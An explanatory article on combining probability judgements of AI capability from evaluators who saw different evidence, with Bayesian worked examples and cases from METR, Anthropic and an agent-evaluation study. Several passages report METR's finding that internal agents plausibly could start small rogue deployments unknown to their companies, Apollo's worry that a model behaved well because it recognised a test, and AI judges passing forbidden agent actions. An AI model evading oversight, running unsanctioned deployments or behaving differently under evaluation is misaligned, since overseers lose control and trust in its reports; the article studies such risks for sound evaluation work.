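# Combining judgements of AI capability from evaluators who saw different evidence

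## Why the same judgements can call for different answers

Decisions about an AI model often depend on what it can do, such as whether it can break into a server without human help or guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Several people or teams may judge the same question, but they seldom see the same evidence. One team might test the model through the customer interface, while another reads the developer's unpublished results. Each arrives at a probability, and somebody has to combine these probabilities into one.

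Statisticians and economists have studied this problem for decades as "opinion pooling" or "forecast aggregation", mostly for judgements by weather forecasters, doctors and political analysts. An evaluator is any person, team or automated system that reports a judgement of what a model can do. The aggregator is the person, team or rule that combines the reports. An evaluator's evidence set is everything the evaluator used to form the judgement.

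The reported numbers alone do not determine the right answer for the group. *Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich, 2008) opens with a group whose members all give some hypothesis a probability of 70%. The group has good reason to say 70% as well if its members all hold the same information, but the right figure may be much higher or much lower if each member reached 70% from separate information. Explaining why requires a few tools from probability theory and a claim to apply them to.

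### A claim that is true or false

"The model is good at hacking" is too vague to have a probability. A claim needs to be either true or false, even if nobody yet knows which, so it has to specify the task, the tools and help the model gets, and the success rate that counts as being able to do it. An example is "given a command line, eight hours and no human help, the model would take control of this test server in at least half of its attempts."

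A report of "60%" that doesn't specify a success rate could mean that the evaluator is 60% sure the model has the capability, or that the model succeeded in six tries out of ten. Combining one number of each kind produces a meaningless figure.

Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, study a related difficulty. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the quantity being judged was either 0 or 1. They let it be an underlying chance whose possible values the aggregator does not know, such as the chance of rain given the state of the atmosphere. For two forecasters with independent evidence, they prove that this change strictly increases the worst-case error of even the best combining rule. Their theorem is about hidden chances, not wording, but a vague capability claim similarly leaves an aggregator unsure what a reported number is a probability of.

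### Odds, evidence and accuracy

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, and a probability of 75% gives odds of 3. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

The prior is the probability held before anyone has seen the evidence in question. It can be based on data, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* example of a doctor who starts from how common each disorder is among patients of the relevant kind. *Inductive Logic* also says that a prior is often too vague for a single number and is better given as a range.

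The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence: how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, joins the two:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the example of an American picked at random from those alive at the start of 2000. The chance that this person died during the year was about 0.9%. Suppose we then learn that the person was 75 or older. People that old made up 57% of those who died but only 5.6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10 and the probability of death rises to about 8%. That probability is still low, despite fairly strong evidence, because the prior was so low.

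The likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence multiply, provided the pieces are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, learning one piece doesn't change the probability of another. This condition is easy to confuse with plain independence, which would be far too strong a requirement. In Dietrich's example, two jurors at a trial each notice something suspicious in the defendant's behaviour. One juror's observation makes the other's more likely because it makes guilt more likely. But if guilt is the only thing that connects the two observations, they become independent once we suppose that the defendant is guilty, or that he is innocent.

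For AI models, the condition can fail for ordinary reasons. Suppose two teams run separate tests but use the same grading software, and the software marks wrong answers as correct. A high score for one team then makes a high score for the other more likely, even if the model lacks the capability. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios would count the software's error twice as evidence of capability.

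An evaluator is calibrated if a fraction p of the claims to which she gives probability p turn out to be true. She can be calibrated without looking at any evidence if she always reports the correct prior. Squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score, also depends on how informed she is, and lower is better. It is the square of the difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A report of 75% has a squared error of 0.0625 if the claim is true and 0.5625 if it is false. An evaluator minimises her expected squared error by reporting the probability she believes.

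### The same flip or two flips

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) illustrate the problem with a coin example in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is the two-headed coin. Each sees one flip land heads and reports 2/3.

The report is correct. The prior odds are 1. Heads is certain with the two-headed coin and has probability 1/2 with the fair one, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The posterior odds are therefore 2, which is a probability of 2/3. If both forecasters watched the same flip, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and the combined answer should still be 2/3. If they watched different flips, the coin has come up heads twice, so the odds are 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 and the combined answer should be 4/5.

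The two reports alone don't show which of these situations the aggregator is in. As Satopää and colleagues point out, a long series of repetitions might reveal whether the forecasters see the same flips, and a single disagreement would prove that they hadn't seen the same flips that time. But with only one pair of matching reports, the aggregator has no basis for choosing between 2/3 and 4/5, whatever formula they use, without knowing or assuming something about who saw what.

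### Nested, overlapping and disjoint evidence

Evidence is nested when the evaluators can be ranked so that each has seen everything the one below has seen, and usually more. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, call such forecasters "Blackwell-ordered", after the statistician David Blackwell. A developer's own testers and an outside team would have nested evidence if the developer's testers had read all of the outside team's records and also had their own internal results.

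Evidence overlaps when the evaluators share some of it but each also has some that the other lacks. For example, the developer and an outside team may have read the same published test report, but the outside team may also have found a way of prompting the model that the developer never tried. Evidence is disjoint when the evaluators share none of it except the background knowledge already included in the prior.

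An evaluator's evidence set includes only the evidence she used. If a reviewer has permission to read every internal file but opens only two, her evidence set is those two files plus whatever she already knew. So one evaluator having greater access than another does not by itself make their evidence nested.

Disjoint evidence does not guarantee conditional independence either. Satopää and colleagues give a construction that shows this, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose days are equally likely to be warm or cold and, independently, equally likely to be windy or still. One forecaster knows only that today is warm, and the other knows only that it is windy. The chance of a storm is 80% on warm, windy days, 60% on days that are only one of the two, and 40% on days that are neither. Each forecaster reports 70%, and someone who knew both facts would say 80%. If the three chances are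 instead 95%, 45% and 55%, both forecasters still report 70%, but the right combination is 95%. With 65%, 75% and 25%, they again report 70%, but the right combination is 65%, lower than either report. Warmth and wind are independent in all three cases, but the right combination depends on how they jointly affect the chance of a storm, which cannot be inferred from the two reports.

### One pair of reports, three right answers

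In this example with made-up numbers, two evaluators and an aggregator judge the claim that a certain model can complete a stated dangerous task, with the tools and success rate specified. Before looking at the model, all three give the claim a 20% probability. Evaluator A tests the model through its public interface and reports 60%. Evaluator B reads the developer's internal results and reports 75%. Both evaluators are calibrated and have applied Bayes' rule correctly.

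In odds, the prior is 1/4, A's report is 1.5 and B's is 3. Dividing each report by the prior gives the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence behind the report. It is 1.5 ÷ (1/4) = 6 for A and 3 ÷ (1/4) = 12 for B.

If B saw everything that A saw, A's report adds nothing, since B has already taken A's evidence into account. The answer is B's 75%. This needs no assumption about independence, and the aggregator does not even need to know the prior. (Had A been the one who saw everything, the answer would be 60%.)

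Suppose instead that their evidence does not overlap and is conditionally independent. Then both likelihood ratios count in full, and the odds are 1/4 × 6 × 12 = 18, a probability of 18/19, or about 95%.

In an intermediate case, A and B both read the same published test report, which has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the rest of their evidence is separate. Dividing A's total of 6 by 3 leaves 2 for A's private evidence, and dividing B's total of 12 by 3 leaves 4 for B's. Counting the shared report once gives odds of 1/4 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 6, or a probability of 86%. This assumes that the shared report, A's private evidence and B's private evidence are conditionally independent of one another.

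| Evidence | Prior odds | Shared | A alone | B alone | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested (B saw all) | 1/4 | 6 | none | 2 | 3 | 75% |
| Overlapping | 1/4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 86% |
| Disjoint | 1/4 | none | 6 | 12 | 18 | 95% |

Two of these answers are higher than either evaluator's report, so no average of the reports could reach them. Each evaluator was right to stop at 60% or 75% given what that evaluator knew, but the aggregator has more information than either of them had, so its higher answers are not overconfident.

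Dietrich shows that, in the disjoint case, an aggregator can combine the judgements without seeing the evidence, provided that everyone starts from a common prior and the evidence is conditionally independent. For two evaluators, the combined odds are the product of the reported odds divided by the prior odds: 1.5 × 3 ÷ 1/4 = 18. The aggregator does have to know the prior, and the answer is sensitive to it. With the same two reports, the answer would be 82% for a prior of 50% and 98% for a prior of 10%. The lower the prior, the stronger the evidence each evaluator must have seen to reach 60% or 75%.

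The same reasoning explains Dietrich's puzzle about the group at 70%. If two members with separate evidence each moved from a prior of 50% to 70%, both found support for the hypothesis, and their combined probability should be about 84%. If they started from a prior of 90%, both found evidence against it, and the combined probability should fall to about 38%, even though each member still thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than false.

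### Disagreement from other causes

So far A and B have differed only in what they saw. Real evaluators also differ in skill and make slips, and these call for different remedies.

*Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) separates a forecaster's systematic bias, which is a matter of skill, from the remaining scatter. If B habitually reports 75% for claims that prove true only half the time, the aggregator should read B's 75% as 50% before combining it with other judgements. This correction is simple when B has a long record of past judgements and stable habits. Researchers have found good calibration among meteorologists, bookmakers and experienced bridge players, who all get plenty of prompt feedback. An evaluator who has judged a handful of AI models, with the truth of many of the claims still unknown, provides much less evidence for estimating bias.

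The remaining scatter has two possible explanations. The traditional one is that all the forecasters are trying to estimate the same ideal probability, and each misses by a random amount. Averaging then makes sense, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The other is that nobody has made an error, and the reports differ because each rests on different information. An average would then discard some of what the forecasters know between them. Satopää and colleagues think random error is a reasonable model for repeated readings from one instrument, but an unlikely one for people who draw on widely different sources. That seems right for A and B, who saw different evidence.

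The distinction between having different evidence and interpreting the same evidence differently is not always clear. In one of the datasets that Satopää and colleagues use, 416 students guessed people's weights from photographs. Every student had the same pictures, yet the guesses varied widely. The model treats the students as having used different parts of the pictures, so it counts a difference in attention as a difference in evidence. It cannot do the same for two people who use the same facts and draw different conclusions. One could give each forecaster a separate probability model to represent their own interpretation, but Satopää and colleagues concede that getting people to spell out such models is hardly possible, and they assume a common one.

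Luck in testing is a separate issue. A model may pass a short test by chance, but a competent evaluator treats a short test as weak evidence, so the reported 60% already reflects that uncertainty.

### Two standards for a good answer

75%, 86% and 95% are all full-evidence answers, meaning the probabilities someone would give after seeing everything A and B saw. Researchers call this imaginary person an oracle or an omniscient expert. The full-evidence answer is the natural ideal for an aggregator. Arieli and colleagues prove that the expected extra squared error of any other answer is the square of its distance from the full-evidence answer, averaged over cases. For example, an aggregator who says 75% when the disjoint answer of 95% is correct adds about 0.04 to an expected squared error that would otherwise be 0.05.

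An aggregator who receives only the reports may be unable to reach that ideal. Arieli and colleagues give an extreme case that amounts to two people each tossing a fair coin in private and judging the claim that the coins landed on different sides. Each person sees only their own coin and correctly reports 50%. The two coins together settle the question, so the full-evidence answer is always 0% or 100%. But the reports are always 50% and 50%, so even an aggregator who understands the set-up perfectly can give no better answer than 50%.

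This is the reason for the more modest standard, the best answer from the reports. It is the most accurate probability anyone could get from the reports alone, given full knowledge of how the evidence tends to be distributed among the evaluators. Satopää and colleagues call it the "revealed" aggregator because it uses only the information revealed in the reports, and they treat it as the relevant target in practice.

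In the nested and disjoint versions of the example with A and B, the two standards give the same answer. An aggregator who knows the prior and which version holds can work it out from the reports, getting 75% in the nested version and 95% in the disjoint one. In the overlapping version, the standards differ. The aggregator can work out that the evidence totals 6 for A and 12 for B, but not how much of each total came from the shared test report. Suppose the aggregator knows that both evaluators read the test report, but not what it contained. If it had a likelihood ratio of 3, the full-evidence answer is 86%, and if it was uninformative, the answer is 95%. If these two possibilities are equally likely given A's 60% and B's 75%, the best answer from the reports is halfway between, about 90%. Someone who had read the test report would know whether 90% was too high or too low, but the aggregator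 can't tell from the evaluators' reports.

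## What different evaluators of an AI model get to see

Real evaluators of AI models rarely have one source of evidence and report one number, as A and B did. A developer's own staff can query versions of a model that the public will never use, read internal test results and retrain the model to see what else it can do. Outside testers get some of this access for a limited time. Reviewers read a report that the developer wrote, government institutes test models under agreements with developers, and outside experts use whatever information is public. The right way to combine their judgements depends on how much evidence they share.

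### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things an outside tester may get: access to the model, information about it, and time.

Black-box access lets testers send prompts and read the answers. Sometimes they also see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, or get a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access also lets them fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) and see some of its inner workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box testers have full access to the internals, including the calculations the model makes while processing a prompt.

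A developer can give evaluators information about the training data, the set-up in which customers will use the model, its own test results and its safety measures. For test results, it might share as little as a yes-or-no statement. OpenAI once told METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That statement offers some reassurance, but METR could not tell from it how strong the internal results were.

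The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. The Code does not specify what these processes involve. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about internal tests | Term in the EU Code | Possible use |
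|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Brief statements about the results | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | The state of the art | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Full reports and transcripts | More innovative | Step-changes, or release decisions that hang on the result |

Access matters most when a model fails a test of a dangerous task. Under black-box testing, the model may be unable to do the task, refusing to do it, or in need of a better prompt. Reading the chain of thought can help distinguish refusal from inability, and fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. Time matters for the same reason. The EU Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about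 a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

Suppose that a model with a given capability would reveal it in 40% of one-week black-box tests and 85% of month-long tests with fine-tuning, and that a model without the capability would never appear to have it. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 in the short test and 0.15 in the long one. With a prior of 20%, the short test lowers the probability that the model has the capability to about 13%, and the long test lowers it to about 4%. An aggregator who heard only that both testers found nothing wouldn't know that the second result should lower the probability more.

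Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue goals of their own, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed low rates of deception, but Apollo was concerned that it might have recognised that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues argue that full internal reports and transcripts could help evaluators tell whether a model is behaving well only because it recognises a test.

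So did the UK's AI Security Institute, which suggests that a government evaluator does not automatically see more than a private one. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports, however, that the institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models before release under voluntary agreements and has focused on national security since 2025. Such an institute may know things about threats that neither the developer nor a private tester knows, in which case its evidence would overlap with theirs even if it saw less of the model.

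### Why developers limit access

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to build a matrix that rates seven types of access against the security risks each might create. A "high" rating means the access is a primary means of attack and the attack would be much harder without it.

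Permission to read a model's internals is rated a high risk for theft, because someone could copy the weights, the numbers learned in training. It is also rated a high risk for accidental exposure. Permission to change the internals is rated a medium risk for theft but a high risk for tampering, since an intruder could alter the model for everyone who uses it later. Querying alone is rated a medium risk for theft, because a person who collects enough answers can train an imitation on them.

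In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model leaked onto a public file-sharing network. Charnock and colleagues add that the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and design, and that an evaluator who works for several developers might carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time.

Both papers conclude that developers can manage most of these risks, for example by letting evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative rather than conclusive. The ratings cover the risks of each type of access but not how much it would improve an evaluator's judgement, so they aren't enough to decide how much access is worth giving.

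### METR's pilot with four companies

The broadest recent attempt to get past these limits is a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether the AI agents these companies used internally could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

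Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR ran its own tests on the models and combined the results with tests of public models, published literature and the findings of a separate exercise inside Anthropic. The pilot doesn't fit neatly into any of the three access levels, because raw chains of thought count as black-box access but the companies' information about their internal use of AI went well beyond the minimum that AL1 implies.

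METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, but they could redact or anonymise information about themselves. They could also leave the pilot without a public announcement until they approved the use of their information. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions.

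METR says that under this arrangement it depends on good relations with the companies, and that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The public therefore has one judgement about four companies' agents, and can't infer from it a judgement about any one company's model.

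### A closer look at one company

METR had tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. The one that followed went deeper but covered only Anthropic, and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there, from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they had data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

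METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

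Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, its technical document about the model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The internal results rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but people outside the company had less evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on the findings, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue for that view.

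The data behind the 1.9 figure seem to include the data behind the older 1.7 figure. This is close to the nested case, so an aggregator should use 1.9 rather than average the two. The 1.9 figure could still be wrong, but the older one adds nothing to it.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and say which depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers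 how to go faster.

### Reviewing a developer's case or building a separate one

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists exercises like these two separately from METR's reviews of developers' own risk assessments. In a review, METR examines an argument the developer has already made, while in an independent assessment it gathers evidence and reaches its own conclusion. This matters for combining judgements because METR's evidence probably relates to the developer's differently in each case.

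A review is close to the nested case. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 report. Anthropic's staff wrote that report and could also consult the data behind it. For an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had the unredacted text and some other materials, all from Anthropic.

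If Anthropic had seen all the evidence the reviewers saw, and everyone were calibrated, an aggregator should adopt Anthropic's judgement and ignore the reviewers'. But these assumptions rule out the problem a review is meant to catch, which is that the developer has drawn the wrong conclusion from its evidence. Reviewers can notice this even if they have no new evidence about the model.

METR's review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is an example of nearly nested evidence. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated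 answers to such surveys. One reason to call the evidence close to nested, rather than nested, is that this research gave METR relevant knowledge that Anthropic may not have used. Another, given in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, is that METR had already seen some of the non-public evidence behind the report through other work with the company.

An independent assessment is more likely to produce overlapping evidence. In the four-company pilot, METR had its own test results and private information from all four companies, which presumably did not see one another's. Each company still knew much about its own models that METR did not. Neither side had all of the other's evidence, so neither judgement could replace the other. But the judgements weren't independent, because METR had based its own partly on information from the companies. An aggregator who treated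 METR and Anthropic as independent sources would double-count the information Anthropic gave METR.

One of METR's reviews falls between the two types. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) deals with the August report, but METR wrote it during its 11 weeks at Anthropic, with access to a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

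Before combining METR's and Anthropic's views on the threshold, an aggregator would need to know what the two organisations disagree about. They might disagree about how much AI was speeding up research, which more evidence could resolve. Or they might agree on that and disagree about how much acceleration the threshold requires. No weighting of the two judgements would resolve this second disagreement, because it is about what the claim means.

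The overlap in what different evaluators see may grow. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic says it is opening its offices and research teams to six people from METR on "employee-like" terms.

### Four evaluators of the same work

METR's exercises don't show how much of a disagreement comes from differences in access alone, because too few evaluators took part and too much of the evidence is private. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measured such disagreements in a much simpler setting, using tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which an AI agent deals with simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agent can change records in a database, and a written policy specifies which changes it may make. Sometimes the agent should refuse a request, such as when a customer wants to cancel a booking that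 isn't eligible for cancellation under the policy.

Two agent models each attempted 90 tasks three times under each of four safeguard settings, producing 2,160 conversations. Four automated evaluators then marked every conversation pass or fail. The benchmark's own scoring had a full answer key with the correct final state of the database and the required actions. An AI judge had only the conversation and the log of the agent's actions. A second version of the judge also had the policy. The fourth evaluator was a simple rule that checked whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent had made one.

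Two people independently labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the answer key or any of the automated verdicts, and then settled their disagreements. They found that the agent had made a change it should not have in 11 of these conversations.

| Evaluator | Evidence | Agreement with people's overall verdict | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's scoring | Full answer key and final database | 77% | 0 |
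| AI judge | Conversation and action log | 50% | 11 |
| AI judge with policy | The same, plus the policy | 52% | 11 |
| Simple rule | Whether a change was due and whether one occurred | 66% | 0 |

When the AI judge marked the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations, and in nearly all the disagreements the judge was more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed, and failed 17 of the 1,153 that the benchmark passed.

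These counts show how little the judge's approval was worth. If we take the benchmark's scoring as the truth, 53% of all conversations were successes, and so were 55% of those that the judge passed. The likelihood ratio of a pass was therefore about 1.07, which is almost no evidence. A fail from the judge was rare but more telling, with a likelihood ratio of about 5 in favour of a real failure. (The benchmark is an imperfect stand-in for the truth, since it matched the human labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly only 82% of the time.)

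More information did not reliably help. The policy made almost no difference to the original judge. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, approved 6 of the 11 forbidden changes without the policy. With the policy it caught all 11, but it also marked as failures 40 of the 55 conversations that the human labellers considered entirely correct. An evaluator can use a document poorly, so a list of what each evaluator received is not enough to determine how much its judgement is worth.

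Im sets out what each evaluator catches and misses instead of ranking them on a single leaderboard, because the evaluators solve different problems. The benchmark's scoring needs an answer key, which a company running a real service usually doesn't have, while the judge can work without one. The simple rule caught every forbidden change but could not detect a permitted change with the wrong details. An aggregator would find this information more useful than a ranking.

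The study is a limited guide to judging dangerous capabilities. The agents were GPT-4.1 models, which were old by 2026, and customer service is easier to score. The two labellers were Im and a colleague from the same organisation, and they found it hard to agree on whether the agent had followed the policy. On that question, no automated evaluator did better than a rule that always answers yes.

### How companies combine the judgements now

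The developer usually combines the evaluators' judgements. It uses outside results to help decide whether a model is safe to release, and it also controls most of the access that produces those results. Mother Jones notes that access for groups like METR is still at the companies' discretion, although state laws and agreements with the White House are beginning to require independent audits. Anthropic, for example, decides where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing the risks of its models, and METR's judgement informs that decision. After METR published its findings on acceleration, McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy.

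The judgements seem to be combined through written argument. Anthropic sets out a case in its risk reports, METR says which parts it finds convincing, and both express their main verdicts in words such as "low" or "plausible". These documents show no sign of a formula that pools different evaluators' probabilities. Such a formula would be hard to apply to verdicts in words, because two evaluators who both call something plausible may have quite different probabilities in mind.

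Besides the survey in its February report, Anthropic had informal staff polls on Slack, its workplace chat system. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. The staff had given them with little thought, and an individual's productivity is different from the pace of a whole company's research. Averaging the 12 with the index's 1.9 would therefore be meaningless.

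METR seems to have chosen its range of 1.3 to 3 times by judgement rather than by formula. The range is wider than the index's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR had reasons to think the index's estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which might exaggerate the real improvement, and the earlier period might have been unusually slow. But the figure could be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

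## Averages and weights

People who combine forecasts by formula nearly always average them. Central banks average predictions of inflation, and financial websites average analysts' predictions of company earnings. Two kinds of average are standard for probabilities.

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities themselves:

combined probability = (A's weight × A's probability) + (B's weight × B's probability)

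The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. With equal weights, A's 60% and B's 75% become 67.5%.

The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds and turns the result back into a probability. The same calculation without logarithms is:

combined odds = (A's odds)^(A's weight) × (B's odds)^(B's weight)

With equal weights, this is the square root of 1.5 × 3, or about 2.12, which is a probability of about 68%.

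The two pools differ much more when one evaluator is almost certain. If A reports 1% and B reports 50%, the linear pool gives 25.5% and the logarithmic pool gives about 9%. If any one evaluator reports 0%, the logarithmic pool gives 0% whatever the others report.

When A gives 60% and B gives 75%, both pools fall below the right answer, which is 75% for nested evidence, 86% for overlapping evidence and 95% for disjoint evidence. Different weights would help only with nested evidence. Neither pool uses the prior. If A and B had started from 90% instead of 20%, the right answer for disjoint evidence would be 33%, but the pools would still give 67.5% and 68%.

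### What a weight can mean

An aggregator might give evaluator B more weight than evaluator A because B has more access, a better record or more confidence, but these reasons don't justify the same weights.

If B has seen everything that A has, and both are calibrated, B should get all the weight. Giving B only two-thirds of the weight because B had "more access" gives a combined estimate of 70%, which is worse than using B's estimate alone. If A has also seen something that B hasn't, there is no theory for converting the amount each has seen into a weight, because twice as many documents may contain ten times as much evidence, or no new evidence at all.

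Past accuracy is a better guide to differences in skill. If two evaluators read the same test results and one regularly misreads such results, the aggregator should rely more on the other.

When evaluators report a margin of error, their estimates can be weighted by confidence. A standard rule for measurements makes each weight inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so an estimate with half the margin gets four times the weight. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, explains that this rule assumes independent, unbiased errors of a known size. It should work well for experts if the confident ones are also accurate, but Cooke finds that this is not generally true in his data.

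### Why fixed weights fail outside the nested case

*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) gives the example of a patient who has an MRI scan and a blood test. One doctor sees only the scan and the other sees only the blood test. Both results are reassuring, and each doctor puts the probability that the patient is healthy at 90%. Someone who saw both results would be more confident than either doctor. If 80% of such patients are healthy and the two tests are conditionally independent, the probability given both results is about 95%, but any weighted average of the doctors' estimates is 90%.

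Averages can also go wrong when the reports differ. Suppose again that someone draws a coin from the basket with one fair coin and one two-headed coin, but the two forecasters watch different flips of it. A forecaster who sees heads gives a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. A forecaster who sees tails gives 0, because a two-headed coin can't land tails.

| Flips | How often | Equal-weight linear pool | Right answer |
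|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 5/8 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| One head, one tail | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Two tails | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

Both forecasters are calibrated, but their average isn't. When the average is 2/3, the coin is two-headed 80% of the time, and when the average is 1/3, it never is. Averaging still beats relying on one forecaster: the expected squared error is 0.139 for the average and 0.167 for either forecaster alone. But an aggregator who understood the set-up could get it down to 0.100, so the average achieves only about 40% of the possible improvement. (The logarithmic pool does better here, at 0.111, because the forecaster who sees tails can veto the two-headed coin. It still gives 2/3 after two heads.)

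Satopää credits Dawid and colleagues (1995) with showing that, when two calibrated forecasters predict a yes-or-no event, a weighted average of their probabilities can't always be the best estimate from their reports unless one forecaster knows everything the other knows. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), among others, extended the result to larger groups. These results concern linear pools with fixed weights, which the aggregator chooses before seeing the reports.

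Better evidence makes calibrated forecasts vary more. A forecaster with no evidence always reports the prior. As her evidence improves, her reports move further from the prior, up in some cases and down in others. If she is calibrated, her expected squared error falls by exactly as much as the variance of her reports rises. The best answer based on all the reports must therefore vary at least as much as any one forecaster's reports. But averaging pulls the reports towards each other, which reduces the variance. In the coin example, the variance is 0.083 for each forecaster, 0.056 for their average and 0.150 for the best answer.

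Satopää uses this reasoning to prove a broader theorem about linear pools, which covers numerical quantities as well as yes-or-no events. Whenever at least two calibrated forecasters get some weight and their reports sometimes differ, the pool has the correct long-run average, but it is not calibrated and tends to stay too close to the prior.

A second theorem covers rules whose weights depend on the reports, such as a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest reports before averaging the rest. Satopää considers any rule that always gives a result strictly between the lowest and highest reports when forecasters disagree. This includes nearly all common averages, and the logarithmic pool if every forecaster has some weight and nobody reports 0% or 100%. He proves that no such rule can always give the best answer from the reports if each forecaster's evidence can take only finitely many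 forms. He constructs an exception with infinitely many forms, but argues that it can't arise in practice because people and computers can process only a finite amount of information.

An average can still be right in particular cases. In another of Satopää's examples, two forecasters judge whether a die has landed on an even number. One knows only whether it landed on 1, and the other knows only whether it landed on 6. If it landed on neither, the first forecaster says 3/5 and the second says 2/5. Together they know that the number is between 2 and 5, so the right answer is 1/2, which is also the average. If the die landed on 1, the first forecaster says 0 and the second still says 2/5. The right answer is 0, but the average is 1/5.

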